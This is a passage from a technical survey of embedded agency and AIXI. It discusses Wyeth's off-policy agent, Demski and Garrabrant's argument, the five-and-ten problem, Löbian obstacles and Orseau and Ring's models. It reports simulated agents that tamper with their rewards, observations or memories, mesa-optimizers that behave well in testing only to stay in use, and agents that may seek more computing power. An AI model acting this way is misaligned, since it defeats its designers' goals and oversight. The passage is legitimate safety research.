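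Wyeth thinks human memory may work in a similar way. He suspects that people reconstruct their past decisions from percepts, such as hearing their own words and seeing their hands move, instead of storing the decisions themselves, though he calls the argument far from rigorous. A more radical step would be to predict the agent's actions along with its percepts, as in the joint variant of AIXI that Wyeth and Hutter examine.

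### Why the agent does not become a spectator

The off-policy agent's computer produces every motor command, with or without a magnet. If the agent studied the computer closely enough, it might conclude that physics determines everything the robot does and that its own choices have no effect.

Wyeth answers that the agent "believes it has free will exactly when it has free will". As long as the machine works, the hypothesis that derives the robot's movements from the physics of its computer makes worse predictions than the hypothesis that the agent's choices take effect. The agent knows its recomputed action with certainty, and the robot carries out that action, but the physical hypothesis has to predict the movement without that knowledge. This is very hard, since AIXI's hypotheses can't include a complete model of a machine that runs AIXI. If the physical hypothesis gave each movement a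 probability of 0.9, its weight relative to the other hypothesis would fall by a factor of about 38,000 over 100 steps. When someone holds a magnet to the computer, the physical hypothesis makes better predictions, because the movement can then be predicted from the physics but not from the agent's choice.

This argument, like the one about the anvil, relies on AIXI being able to combine different rules for different circumstances. Wyeth assumes that if people can easily describe a useful theory in words, AIXI will have a short program for it and will come to act on it. This assumption is plausible for such a large hypothesis class, but he does not prove that it holds in these cases.

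### Guidance, side effects and computing power

The off-policy agent is not safe at first. Wyeth assumes that engineers teach it about the outside world and tamper with its computer harmlessly before they give it powerful actuators. An agent that found an anvil before this training would have no evidence about tampering with its computer. He compares the engineers to parents, and expects that practical systems would need a handful of other tricks.

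The method also requires the agent's program and record of percepts to be intact, since the agent calculates its past actions from them. If a magnet changed the stored percepts, the agent would reconstruct choices it never made and might attribute the difference to the environment. Bensinger's objection about tampering that erases its own traces therefore still applies. Wyeth's theorem covers only interference between the choice of an action and its execution, and the world can interfere with an agent in other ways.

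Even with good training, the agent learns about its physical basis only through side effects on its performance. Wyeth thinks the agent may be unable to suspect that it is part of the universe just from observing that computers exist, but he knows of no example where this would cause a practical problem. He also thinks the agent can't do anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that one exists as an observer of a certain kind, but he doubts that this matters in practice. In *Anvil Problem*, Fox acknowledges that the missing self-model can look like a detail that an abstract theory has to leave out, but considers an understanding of self-analysis and self-modification essential for research on future AI.

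Real agents can only approximate AIXI, which raises a further problem. Their recomputed actions would also be approximations, and would improve with more computing power. After getting a faster computer, an agent might find that some of its past actions differ from the ones it now computes. It might classify those actions as corrupted, notice that they became rarer as its computer improved, and conclude that more computing power reduces corruption. It would then have a reason to seek more computing power. Wyeth thinks this could happen under some methods of approximation, but he has not been able to prove it because the approximations might not converge stably.

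One of Wyeth's readers argued that upgrades are harder for such an agent to understand than damage. An agent with a rough model of itself can predict fairly well what it would lose by becoming slower or less capable, but it can't easily predict what a version of itself ten times as capable would achieve, especially if that version went on to improve itself. Wyeth agreed that gains in intelligence may be harder to understand than losses, and called it an open question whether this version of AIXI can pursue more computing power.

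## The argument that the boundary itself is the defect

Wyeth's version of AIXI can learn that a magnet interferes with its actions, but it still makes its choices from outside the world. The other repairs also leave some part of the agent outside. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, argue that a theory of agency has to give up the separation between agent and world. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and first published the argument as a series of posts in 2018. They survey four groups of open problems and treat them all as parts of one question, how an agent can work when it belongs to the world it acts on.

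### Alexei and Emmy

The argument begins by comparing two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he can treat as a function from button presses to images. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing and work out how each one would respond. He never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can change him. AIXI is a good theory of Alexei, but there is no comparable theory of Emmy, who lives inside the environment she is trying to improve.

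Four facts set agents like Emmy apart. Each removes something that AIXI relies on, and each suggests a group of problems.

| Fact about an embedded agent | What AIXI has instead | Subproblem |
|---|---|---|
| It has no fixed input and output channels | A function from actions to outcomes, which it can maximise | Decision theory |
| It is smaller than its world | Complete hypotheses about the world, one of which may be true | Embedded world-models |
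| It can reason about itself and improve itself | A guarantee that the same maximiser will make every later choice | Robust delegation |
| It consists of the same kind of parts as its world | No inner workings that could go wrong | Subsystem alignment |

The facts overlap. For example, an agent can improve itself because it has parts. A world much larger than the agent may also contain copies of it, which makes it unclear where the agent's output channel is.

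Demski and Garrabrant object to AIXI because it defines rational behaviour by means of an agent much bigger than its environment, not because nobody could run it. They accept that a theorist can learn from a model that needs far too much computation to use, and they say AIXI explains one aspect of real agents, the part that resembles Bayesian learning over a good enough set of hypotheses. But an embedded agent has to solve further problems that are different in kind, so an approximation of AIXI that needed less computation would not solve them.

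### Five dollars or ten

To choose the best action, an agent has to compare what would happen under each one. In AIXI's formula the action is an input to the environment, so the agent can insert any action and calculate the result. Emmy's action is a fact about her world, and only one action will actually happen. If she already knows that she will not take action $A$, then $P(A)=0$, and the probability of a consequence $B$ given $A$ is

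$$P(B\mid A)=\frac{P(A\text{ and }B)}{P(A)}=\frac00 .$$

The five-and-ten problem shows that reasoning by logical proof does not solve her problem. An agent wants as much money as possible and can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It knows its own program and the program of its world, which pays out whichever bill the agent takes. The agent spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five, I get $x$, and if I take the ten, I get $y$". If it finds a proof of one in which $x$ is greater than $y$, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

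It seems the agent could never find such a proof. But let $P$ be the statement "if the agent takes the five, it gets 5, and if it takes the ten, it gets 0".

1. Suppose that $P$ has a proof. An agent that searches for long enough finds it and takes the five.
2. The first half of $P$ is then true, because the world pays 5. The second half is true as well, because the agent doesn't take the ten and logic counts any "if" statement with a false condition as true.
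3. So if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true. The agent's own logical system can carry out this reasoning.
4. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, says that a system that can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true" can also prove $P$.

So $P$ does have a proof, and the agent takes the five. The proof is valid, so thinking for longer doesn't help.

Making the agent slightly uncertain about its own action removes the division by zero, but its comparison of actions can still be absurd. Suppose a robot almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects a damaged robot to do harmful things, so it concludes that going right is bad, although nothing is wrong with the path on the right.

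Another remedy is to make the agent occasionally take random actions and learn from the results. But a random action can have different consequences from the same action taken as a rule. Suppose an excellent judge of character is interviewing someone for a job as a security guard. A single random theft might go unnoticed or unpunished, but the interviewer would reject an applicant who was generally willing to steal.

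Demski and Garrabrant argue that nobody can say how to compare actions correctly once the action is no longer an input. They are not predicting that future machines will lose money by failing to take the ten dollars, and people have no trouble taking it. The problem looks easy to an outsider because the outsider has already separated the agent from the world and can imagine different agents in its place. Most of the difficulty is in making that separation, which Emmy has to do from inside the world.

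### A map that changes the road

When an AIXI agent's world contains a second AIXI, none of the agent's hypotheses correctly describes that world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses this case to show that AIXI fails as a model of an embedded agent.

Demski and Garrabrant use an example in which the agent's computing power makes no difference. Someone has to map the final route of a road that is still under construction. The builders will see the map and deliberately build a different route. No definite map can be accurate, because the map is part of the world and changes what it describes.

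A map can still be accurate if it gives probabilities. Suppose there are two possible routes, and the builders choose whichever one the map gives the lower probability, or toss a coin if the probabilities are equal. The only accurate map gives each route a probability of ½. Game theory resolves rock-paper-scissors in the same way, by having each player choose each move with probability 1/3. Reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that can themselves call the oracle, apply the idea to agents that reason about one another. But an agent with such an oracle still has unlimited computing power and knows every consequence of its beliefs.

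Emmy is smaller than her world, but she might still have the right hypothesis about it. She might know the true laws of physics and the initial conditions and be unable to work out what follows from them. This is logical uncertainty, and Bayes's rule can't handle it, because the rule adjusts the weight of a hypothesis according to the probability it assigned to an observation, so the agent has to know what the hypothesis predicts. Starting with a prior over mathematical statements and updating it on each new proof doesn't work well either. No computable prior is consistent with every consequence of a rich enough theory, and the agent's beliefs can swing back and forth without settling.

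AIXI keeps some of its guarantees even when none of its hypotheses is true. Its predictions are never much worse than those of any predictor in its mixture. If that predictor has a prior weight of $2^{-20}$, the extra loss is at most 20 bits over the agent's whole life. But the existing optimality results for AIXI's *actions* all assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is one of its hypotheses. Without that assumption, the agent's beliefs may oscillate forever, and its estimates of averages, hidden quantities and causes may be badly wrong.

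### Helping a toddler

Robust delegation is the problem of handing one's goals to a more capable agent, which may be a machine that a person builds or one's own future self. The problem includes self-modification because Emmy's future self is, to her, one more part of the environment, so keeping her goals while she learns is similar to building a successor that shares them.

The difficulty is clearest from the side of the successor, which is like someone trying to help a toddler achieve its goals. The toddler may behave too erratically to have any goals, or it may want something that makes no sense to a person who understands the world better. The helper can also make the toddler seem to want almost anything by choosing the right questions, as Dewey's value learner could with its leading question about coffee. As the helper becomes more capable, the toddler becomes less able to supervise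 it.

The weaker agent has to trust a successor whose choices it can't predict, just as a driver planning a trip to an unfamiliar city chooses the route in advance but leaves the details to her later self. Standard decision theory can't account for this kind of trust because it assumes that an agent knows all the consequences of its beliefs. Under that assumption, an agent that expects to act rationally tomorrow must already know what it will do in every case. AIXI's inner maximisations rest on the same assumption.

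Demski and Garrabrant also discuss wireheading under this heading. AIXI's programmers could build its reward button into the agent as an intelligent box that punishes attempts to modify it, but the agent would still gain by defeating the box. Dewey's agents instead use their current utility function to evaluate each plan's expected results. If the box does this evaluation, it gives a low score to any plan to hack it. With this change, Demski and Garrabrant write, the problem "vanishes". The designer still has to specify the utility function, and an agent that takes its goal from people may still gain by changing them, as Hibbard feared.

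They relate these cases to Goodhart's law, under which a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once people use it as a target. One partial remedy is to optimise less, as a quantilizer does. It ranks a trusted range of actions by an imperfect score and picks at random from the top fraction $f$. If the score overrates actions in the trusted range by at most $c$ on average, it overrates the quantilizer's choice by at most $c/f$ on average. With $c=0.01$, choosing from the top tenth limits this average error to 0.1, and choosing from the top hundredth limits it to 1. But a quantilizer has no particular reason to build its successor as another quantilizer, so the limit may not hold after the first self-improvement.

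### The stairs and the house

AIXI is a formula and has no parts with aims of their own. A real agent has to divide its work. One that builds houses might create a subsystem to build stairs. If the subsystem optimizes only the stairs, it may spoil the house to improve them. If it optimizes the entire house, it is a second house-building agent, and the division has saved no effort. It should optimize the stairs as part of a house, but nobody knows how to specify that goal in general.

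The risk is greater when the agent finds a subsystem by searching through many possible programs instead of designing it. A powerful search might return a program that is itself an optimizer (a mesa-optimizer) with a different goal. It could perform well during testing only because that keeps it in use. Evolution is the usual precedent, which selected organisms for reproduction and produced people who want many other things.

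Testing alone gives little protection. Suppose an engineer wants a program that only ever prints 1, and has a candidate that is $L$ bits long but whose code they can't understand. Some programs of this length print 1 for a very long time and then print 0. To rule out all of them by observation, the engineer would have to watch the output for a time that grows like the Busy Beaver function of $L$, which outgrows every computable function. Averaging over all programs of that length does not help, because their number grows only exponentially.

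### One root or several faults

The earlier repairs fit this diagnosis in that each drops one assumption and depends on the others. Wyeth's off-policy agent can cope with altered actions, but only while its record of percepts is intact. The realistic agent that Everitt and colleagues studied rewrites itself safely as long as nothing in the world responds to its code. Treating missing probability as death allows the percepts to end but leaves the policy perfect until they do. Some repairs rebuild the boundary elsewhere. BoMAI works in a sealed room, and the virtual agent proposed for Botworld needs a backup that the other robots can't touch.

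This pattern is weaker evidence for a common root than it seems, since several unrelated faults would also need several repairs. Stronger evidence would be repairs in one area that keep failing because of an unsolved problem in another, and Demski and Garrabrant give examples. Random exploration teaches an agent about its options only if its hypotheses are good enough, and a Bayesian correction for overrated options depends on the same condition. The lack of realizability therefore causes trouble in decision theory and robust delegation as well as in world-modelling. In another example, the quantilizer 	controls Goodhart's law only until it has to build a successor.

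Being part of the world and having too few resources to model it are separate conditions, although the argument usually treats them together. An agent with a reflective oracle can be part of a world that it models correctly and still have unlimited computing power.

Wireheading fits the diagnosis least well. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter attribute it to reinforcement learning, which gives an agent a reason to gain power to intervene in its own reward. The remedy that Demski and Garrabrant recommend changes only the agent's objective, and Dewey's agents are as separate from their environment as AIXI is. A reward-maximiser that is moved into the world with the same objective has more things to tamper with.

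### Six targets for tampering

Majha and colleagues listed these targets by moving AIXI's parts into the environment in stages. They use causal influence diagrams, which have an arrow from each quantity to every quantity it affects. In their fullest diagram, an observation function $O_t$ turns the world's state $s_t$ into an observation $o_t$, an update function $B_t$ turns observations into a belief $b_t$ about the state, and a reward function $R_t$ produces the reward $r_t$. The designer wants the agent's actions to affect only the state, but an embedded agent may be able to change any of the other six.

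Whether it has a reason to do so depends on what determines the reward.

| The reward depends on | Targets that can raise it | What a cleaning robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| The state of the world | $r_t$ and $R_t$ | Overwrite the stored reward |
| The robot's observations | Also $o_t$ and $O_t$ | Close its eyes to the dirt |
| The robot's beliefs | Also $b_t$ and $B_t$ | Edit its memory to say that the floor is clean |

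In the first row, the robot gains nothing by changing its observations, because no arrow leads from them to the reward. The third row challenges Hibbard's proposal to compute utility from a learned model. A robot rewarded for believing the floor is clean won't close its eyes, since that gives it no evidence that the floor is clean, but it could write the belief directly into its memory.

This objection applies only to an agent whose utility depends on what it will later believe. A robot whose present utility function concerns the dirt itself can predict that the dirt will remain after it edits its memory, so it gains nothing from the edit. The hedonistic and realistic agents differed in the same way. The agents in these diagrams maximise the reward number they receive, whatever produces it. The taxonomy therefore shows what embedding allows reward-maximisers to do, not what every embedded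 agent would do.

Majha and colleagues also give formal definitions. For an environment $q$, let $\Pi(q)$ be the set of all policies. An agent is dualistic if its actions have a direct effect only on the state, and its policies form the set $\Pi_D(q)$. Any other agent is partially embedded, with policies $\Pi_P(q)$. An environment is non-simple if neither set equals $\Pi(q)$. A partially embedded agent is then

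- *wirehead-vulnerable* if $\Pi_D(q)\neq\Pi_P(q)$ in every non-simple environment;
- *strongly wirehead-vulnerable* if $\Pi_D(q)\cap\Pi_P(q)=\varnothing$ in every non-simple environment.

The weaker condition describes an agent that may sometimes wirehead, and the stronger one an agent that always does. No one yet has a reliable way to tell which condition an agent meets. The definitions compare sets of policies without referring to reward or the designer's goal, so they also count some welcome changes as wireheading, such as an agent improving a badly designed sensor. Majha and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

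Majha and colleagues tested four of the six targets in the AIXIjs software. An approximation of AIXI moved around a grid of between 7 by 7 and 20 by 20 squares, looking for a dispenser that gave rewards. It was given the whole layout except the dispenser's position. It could tamper by stepping on a blue square. In the original demonstration, this replaced every later reward with the largest whole number JavaScript handles safely, about $10^{16}$. They added versions in which the square replaced the reward function, the observations or the observation function. The agent sometimes failed to tamper when it planned only a few steps ahead, but it tampered consistently in every version when it planned far enough ahead.

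These results are unsurprising, since the designers built the opportunity into the map and the agent only had to plan a path to it. They do confirm that each route works for a reward-maximiser with limited computing power. Ring and Orseau's agents wireheaded even though their programs stayed outside the world, because they could reach the delusion box. In both settings the agent pursues a signal and can reach the mechanism that produces it, and removing the boundary does not change that.

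### The case for building on AIXI

Wyeth holds that researchers have overstated AIXI's philosophical problems, and that a theory of embedded agency should develop out of AIXI. He first presented his replies to AIXI's critics as rebuttals of nearly everything they had said, but later called that a drastic overstatement and granted that many of the criticisms are roughly correct. He still finds them too informal. He argues that if AIXI can't model an agent that improves itself, a precise account of why would help to show when self-improvement can arise, much as computer scientists prove theorems about the obstacles they meet. He looked for a solid proof that AIXI fails as an embedded agent and didn't find one, so he and Hutter investigated the question and obtained both positive and negative results.

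He also gives practical reasons for expecting a small modification of AIXI to be enough. Evolution seems to have managed with rough measures such as pain, and people who believed in souls still discovered neuroscience. Many people expect large language models to lead to general intelligence, although nothing in their standard training addresses embeddedness.

Demski and Garrabrant had anticipated much of this. They agree that evolution produced human brains without understanding agency, but reply that it did so by brute-force search, which is how an agent acquires subsystems with goals of their own. They also say they don't expect AI systems to be bad at counterfactuals or at modelling the world. They worry that developers will build powerful systems while thinking about them with the wrong concepts. Examples of working agents therefore don't count heavily against their argument, but the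 argument also gives no direct reason to expect a system like AIXI to fail in practice.

### Is the theory of agency confused?

In 2026 Wyeth took up the underlying disagreement in an essay named after the slogan *We are confused about agency*. Researchers influenced by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute often use the slogan to argue for delaying AI until certain mathematics is complete. Wyeth is about 65 percent confident that it is simply wrong. Statistics, economics, game theory and learning theory already share powerful concepts for describing agents, and he thinks these are probably enough to express most of what a theory needs.

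Wyeth compares agency to biological life. Life has general principles, such as evolution, and general limits, such as thermodynamic ones, but also many mechanisms that no single elegant theory covers. Agency may be intricate in the same way without being confusing. He does find some topics confusing, including how one system could reliably allow another to correct it, and would prefer researchers to focus on those.

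One reader replied that the slogan instead means that the field has a paradigm, expected-utility maximisation, with enough anomalies to suggest that a much better one exists. On this reading, researchers should treat the clearest anomalies as clues. A physicist before Einstein could have pointed out that many equations used space and time successfully, and advised people to focus on confusions relevant to their immediate problems. That advice would have steered them away from relativity.

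Wyeth answered that expected-utility maximisation works well for ideal agents, but he saw no reason to expect an equally clean theory for agents with limited resources. Different models might suit different aspects of agency. He found the comparison with Einstein strained and considered AI safety closer to the moon landing, an engineering project with scientific subproblems. A further reply placed current safety research at about the stage of the first rocket equation. It also argued that a good theory of limited agents should turn into the theory of ideal agents as the limits disappear. Wyeth pointed out that this condition on such a theory is not evidence that the theory exists.

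The history of biology supports both sides to some extent. One reader, whom Demski had named as someone who thinks everyone is very confused about agency, noted that biologists shared plenty of knowledge before Darwin, and that even in 1900 they knew nothing of the networks through which genes regulate one another. A field can therefore lack fundamental concepts without noticing. Wyeth suspects that the theory of agency is more formal and more unified than biology was in 1800, though he says he doesn't know the history well enough to be sure. He and the reader agreed that researchers lack the concepts to align AI, but still disagreed about whether those concepts belong to the core of a general theory of agency or whether researchers can look for them directly.

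Wyeth's claim about ideal agents is the weakest part of his answer. The five-and-ten problem does not depend on limited resources. An ideal Bayesian agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so if it knows its own program, it also knows its own action, and the comparison between actions breaks down. AIXI avoids this only because it treats its actions as inputs and cannot represent its own program. Expected utility works well for ideal agents that are separate from their world, but that separation is what is in dispute. The anomaly is therefore real, but that doesn't mean a single new theory will remove it and all the others.

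### AIXI and current machine learning

A second 2026 essay, *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, defends AIXI as a middle ground between abstract work on agency and the study of actual machine-learning systems. In Wyeth's view, safety research depends on how much access to a system's internals it assumes. In the AIXI picture, a planner pursues certain goals using a learned model. People can see the model's predictions but mostly can't see how it works. He thinks this picture has turned out to be fairly accurate. Language models begin as predictors whose probabilities people can read, and developers then train them with rewards.

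He suggests that objections about embeddedness matter less if AI develops gradually. So far, AI has contributed to its own improvement by speeding up software engineering, not by rewriting its own program and proving the result trustworthy. He admits one important mismatch, which is that reinforcement learning produces a system that acts without displaying any explicit plan, so the AIXI picture may exaggerate how much people can see.

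A reader who shares his enthusiasm for AIXI objected that it leaves out inner alignment, the question of whether a trained system pursues the objective its developers trained it on. The question doesn't arise for AIXI, which has its objective by definition. Inner alignment is a version of the subsystem problem and the part of the embedded-agency argument closest to current practice.

Wyeth replied that something similar can happen to AIXI. The mechanism that produces AIXI's reward is part of its environment, so AIXI has to learn how it works. If its prior favours a badly mistaken hypothesis about the mechanism, AIXI may behave as if it had the wrong goal and never gather the evidence to correct itself. Wyeth recognises that the similarity is only partial, because AIXI would still be trying to maximise reward, whereas a trained system might not be.

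Wyeth lists several ways in which a trained system might stop pursuing reward. The move from training to deployment could change what its learned objective refers to. It could reflect on its situation and come to regard reward as just another physical event. Or it might have preferred some substitute for reward all along and behaved well until circumstances changed. Conversations with Michael Cohen made him less worried about the last two. Developers reward these systems across a very wide range of tasks, and if a system's abilities survive a change of circumstances, its pursuit of reward might too. That is a conjecture about how training generalises, and AIXI's theory can't settle it. Wyeth says his remaining confusion seems related to embedded agency, though he isn't convinced this is the right description.

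In July 2026 he helped to found AIXI Labs, a small non-profit in London, to pursue the programme. Wyeth is executive director, Hutter is research director and Aram Ebtekar is founding research scientist. The lab studies risks and safety measures in variants of AIXI and plans to test the most promising ideas on agents built from language models. Its founders believe that reinforcement-learning agents that keep learning over long periods will come to resemble some version of AIXI as they grow more powerful, though the founders are unsure how closely. The critic who described reward as a signal from the designer was objecting to this belief.

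Wyeth provisionally adopts a weaker position, known among the founders as the "modest stance". He takes AIXI to be the simplest model in which the difficulties of aligning a superintelligence still arise. On this view, AIXI can be wrong about many features of real agents as long as the important difficulties appear in it or one of its variants. Wireheading, bad priors and irreversible mistakes clearly do. Conflict between an agent's own parts is harder to find because AIXI has no parts, and Wyeth's deranged hypothesis is so far only an analogue of such conflict.

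## Theories that start with the agent inside the world

Orseau and Ring began to remove the boundary between agent and world years before Demski and Garrabrant argued that a theory of agency has to give it up. In Orseau and Ring's 2011 papers, the world could overwrite an agent's program, but a device outside the world still ran the program, and the agent kept a perfect record of its past. They dropped both assumptions in 2012, in one paper about memory and another about computation.

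### A memory that the world can edit

In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring protect the agent's program but let the environment rewrite the agent's record of the past. At each step, the environment gives the agent a complete list of past actions and observations, which may be false, and the agent chooses its next action as if the list were true. The agent still has unlimited computing power.

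It can detect some forgeries by recomputing its own choices, as Wyeth's off-policy agent does. If the list contains an action that the agent would not have taken after the observations listed before it, the list is false. But an environment can easily forge a list that passes this test. Suppose it repeatedly lets the list grow by ten steps, deletes the last five, and changes the final remaining observation. Every action on the list still agrees with the observations before it, so the list looks genuine, although about half of what happened to the agent is missing.

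A reliable clock would expose this trick, because the list would be too short. The environment can still replace the whole list with a false one of the right length if it can predict what the agent would have done. Orseau and Ring argue informally that it can do this to the prediction-seeking agent, whose behaviour becomes computable once it has stopped making errors. The environment could then switch forever between a past in which every observation was 0 and one in which every observation was 1. The reward-seeking agent has the same weakness in worlds where it stops exploring. The knowledge-seeking agent is harder to fool because no environment can go on predicting its actions. An environment that did so could make some fact discoverable only through an action the agent never takes, and the agent would then fail to learn that fact, contrary to its convergence theorem. Orseau and Ring conclude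 that an environment can forge this agent's past only finitely many times without detection. They admit that the argument has a gap, since an environment might be able to turn one consistent past into another without predicting anything.

Their third theorem shows that an agent with an unreliable memory may need to act at random. Suppose the agent has two actions and the environment gives it the same memory, "blank", in steps 2 and 3. The environment notes which action the agent takes in step 2. From then on, it pays a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes the other action. Whenever the agent repeats the noted action, it pays nothing and resets the memory to "blank". A deterministic agent always does the same thing with the same memory, so it repeats its action forever and earns nothing. An agent that tosses a fair coin earns ½ per step on average. With $k$ equally likely actions, the average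 is $1-1/k$. (Orseau and Ring give it as $1/k$, which is correct only for two actions.)

AIXI never needs to randomise, because in the ordinary loop between agent and environment some deterministic policy always does at least as well as any random one. An agent with an intact memory would notice that its action had failed and try the other one. Randomising makes up for the missing memory, so the theorem gives no reason to randomise where memory is reliable.

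An agent that knows its memory may be false has a harder problem. It doesn't know how many steps have passed. To judge which past led to its present memory, it has to know how it would have acted, which depends on the same judgement. Orseau and Ring avoid this circle by treating all sequences of actions of the same length as equally likely. The probability of a memory $m$ is then

$$\rho^*(m)=\sum_q w_q\sum_t\frac{\gamma_t}{\Gamma}\cdot\frac{\bigl|\{a_{1:t}: q \text{ returns } m \text{ after } a_{1:t}\}\bigr|}{|A|^t},$$

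where $w_q$ is the prior weight of environment $q$, $|A|$ is the number of actions, and $\Gamma$ is the sum of the discount factors $\gamma_t$. The last fraction is the share of action sequences that lead to $m$ at step $t$.

Suppose the memory is a row of twenty 1s. An environment that copies the agent's actions into its memory produces this row for only one of the $2^{20}$ possible action sequences. An environment that adds a 1 at every step produces it whatever the agent does. The agent should therefore conclude that its environment always adds 1s, rather than that the agent itself chose 1 twenty times. The formula depends on an arbitrary choice of discount factors. Orseau and Ring suspect that no perfect way of assigning these probabilities exists.

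### Space-time embedded intelligence

The second paper starts from two existing definitions. Legg's measure scores an agent by its expected reward across all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. AIXI has the highest score, but it would compute forever without acting. Stuart Russell's 1995 definition, bounded optimality, instead selects the best program that a given computer can run. If the program has not produced an action by the end of a time step, perhaps a hundredth of a second, the computer performs a default action.

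Orseau and Ring combine the two. Their agent has $\tilde t$ steps of computation per cycle and $\tilde l$ bits for its code and memory, and it outputs an action and the program it will run next. At this stage the agent is still separate from its environment.

They then move the agent's code and memory into the environment, which can change any of their bits. Actions and observations no longer need separate channels, because the environment can write directly into the agent's memory. As a result, no reward-seeking agent can do as well as every other agent in all worlds, even in the long run, because for any program there is a world that always gives that program a reward of 0 and all others a reward of 1.

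Finally, they remove the outside device and let the world run the program. The limit $\tilde t$ disappears, since the world's own laws determine how much the agent can compute. The limit $\tilde l$ now applies only to the initial program, and represents how many bits the programmers are prepared to write. The best initial program is

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}}V(\pi_1),\qquad
V(\pi_{1:t-1})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{1:t-1})\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr].$$

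Here $\pi_t$ is the state of the agent's bits at step $t$, $\Pi^{\tilde l}$ is the set of programs of at most $\tilde l$ bits, $\rho$ gives the probability of each next state, and $u$ is the utility of the sequence of states so far. AIXI's formula has a maximisation at every step, but this one has a single maximisation, which the programmers perform at the start. After that, the world's laws determine what happens to the bits. The agent's decisions are part of that process, and the formula does not mention them separately.

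Orseau and Ring illustrate the idea with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules. The agent is a square of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", stays intact. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart. Suppose a glider will arrive in step 5, from the left or the right with equal probability, and a heart that avoids it lasts 100 steps. One program spends eight steps calculating the glider's direction before it moves, so its heart survives only four steps. Another moves left immediately and escapes half the time, so its heart survives $\tfrac12\cdot4+\tfrac12\cdot100=52$ steps on average. The second program therefore scores higher on the measure. No separate penalty for slow thinking is needed, because the delay already lowers the expected utility.

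The agent can leave its original cells, grow, or merge with its surroundings. After the first step, $\pi_t$ can represent the state of the whole world, so the utility function can count live cells anywhere on the grid. The agent's program does not have to contain this function. If the function refers to the world rather than to a reward register, a program that only changes its own inputs scores badly.

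The definition also avoids the problem of self-reference because it scores every program on its effects. The best program may or may not model itself, depending on what works in its world. Orseau and Ring add that the programmers are part of the environment, so one can ask which worlds were likely to produce a given agent. One can't ask this within AIXI's theory, because it assumes that the agent exists from the first step.

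### What the measure leaves to the designer

Orseau and Ring say that their equation "precisely represents the goal" of people trying to build artificial general intelligence. That is plausible, but the equation doesn't help those people much, because it requires $\rho$, which describes how the world will treat the agent's bits, and Orseau and Ring acknowledge that they have little insight into $\rho$. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, objects that a designer who can supply $\rho$ has already described their beliefs about the world, so the equation explains little about how an agent inside the world could learn.

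Using AIXI's universal distribution for $\rho$ would create the opposite problem. The programmers would have to choose the initial bits without knowing what machine would run them, and a string that is a good program on one computer can be meaningless on another. With assumptions this weak, they would have almost no reason to prefer one program to another.

One proposed compromise starts from a known computer architecture and multiplies a hypothesis's weight by a number $p$ between 0 and 1 each time the hypothesis breaks the architecture's rules. With $p=0$, the agent assumes its computer always works as specified, which restores the old separation between agent and environment. With a small positive $p$, programmers can still write for the computer they have, but the separation is only partly restored, because the agent can learn from evidence that a magnet or a hacker can alter its computer.

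### Approving a successor by proof

When a self-improving agent designs its successor, it faces the same problem its programmers did, which is to work out whether the new agent will behave well. Fallenstein and Soares studied agents that approve a successor only when they find a proof that it will behave well.

In one design, the agent has a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and an untrusted component, called the suggester, that proposes an action together with a formal proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent checks the proof and takes the proposed action if the proof is valid. Otherwise it takes the fallback. Rewriting its own code counts as an action. People who believe that the proof system, $T$, proves only true statements can conclude that this agent never does worse than its fallback, but the agent can't reach the same conclusion about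 a successor with the same design.

Suppose the agent controls the gate of a dam. Its successor will read the water level, and will open the gate only if it finds a proof in $T$ that opening it is safe at that level. The agent wants to prove that its successor will never open the gate when doing so is unsafe.

1. By reading the successor's code, the agent can prove that it opens the gate only at levels where $T$ proves that opening is safe.
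2. The agent now needs to prove that, at every level, opening the gate is safe if $T$ proves that it is.
3. By Löb's theorem, which also caused the five-and-ten problem, $T$ can prove this only if it can already prove that opening the gate is safe at every level.

Opening the gate is not safe during a flood, so a trustworthy $T$ cannot prove that it is. The agent therefore can't approve its successor, even if the successor is an exact copy of itself. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem, known as the Löbian obstacle, in 2013. The agent can't solve it by adding the general assumption that everything $T$ proves is true. When applied to $0=1$, that assumption implies that $T$ is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system of this kind that proves its own consistency is inconsistent.

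Too much trust in a successor causes a different failure. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. It can press the button now or wait one step without changing. If it waits, its next version will either press the button or have an argument that the button will be pressed later. The agent concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it waits. Every later version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. The Löbian obstacle prevents an agent that uses the standard axioms of set theory from justifying the wait, so that agent presses the button.

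One partial solution uses a series of proof systems, each of which adds the assumption that everything the previous one proves is true. An agent that uses the seventh extension can approve a successor that uses the sixth, but after seven rewrites it has no extensions left. Fallenstein found a better series, which never ends and lets an agent using one system trust some of what the next one proves. The agent can trust only proofs that something holds at every step, where a computation can check each step, such as a proof that the agent never destroys the world. The claim that someone will eventually press the button does not have this form. Comparisons of discounted utility can be put into this form if the utilities and discount factors are computable, so an agent can approve rewrites indefinitely.

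The obstacle also affects Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. By default the machine continues as it is, so it has to prove that a rewrite is better than continuing. But it can't prove that its own proof system is consistent. If the system were inconsistent, the machine might later accept any proposal, including the best one. It can't rule this out, so it can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than continuing.

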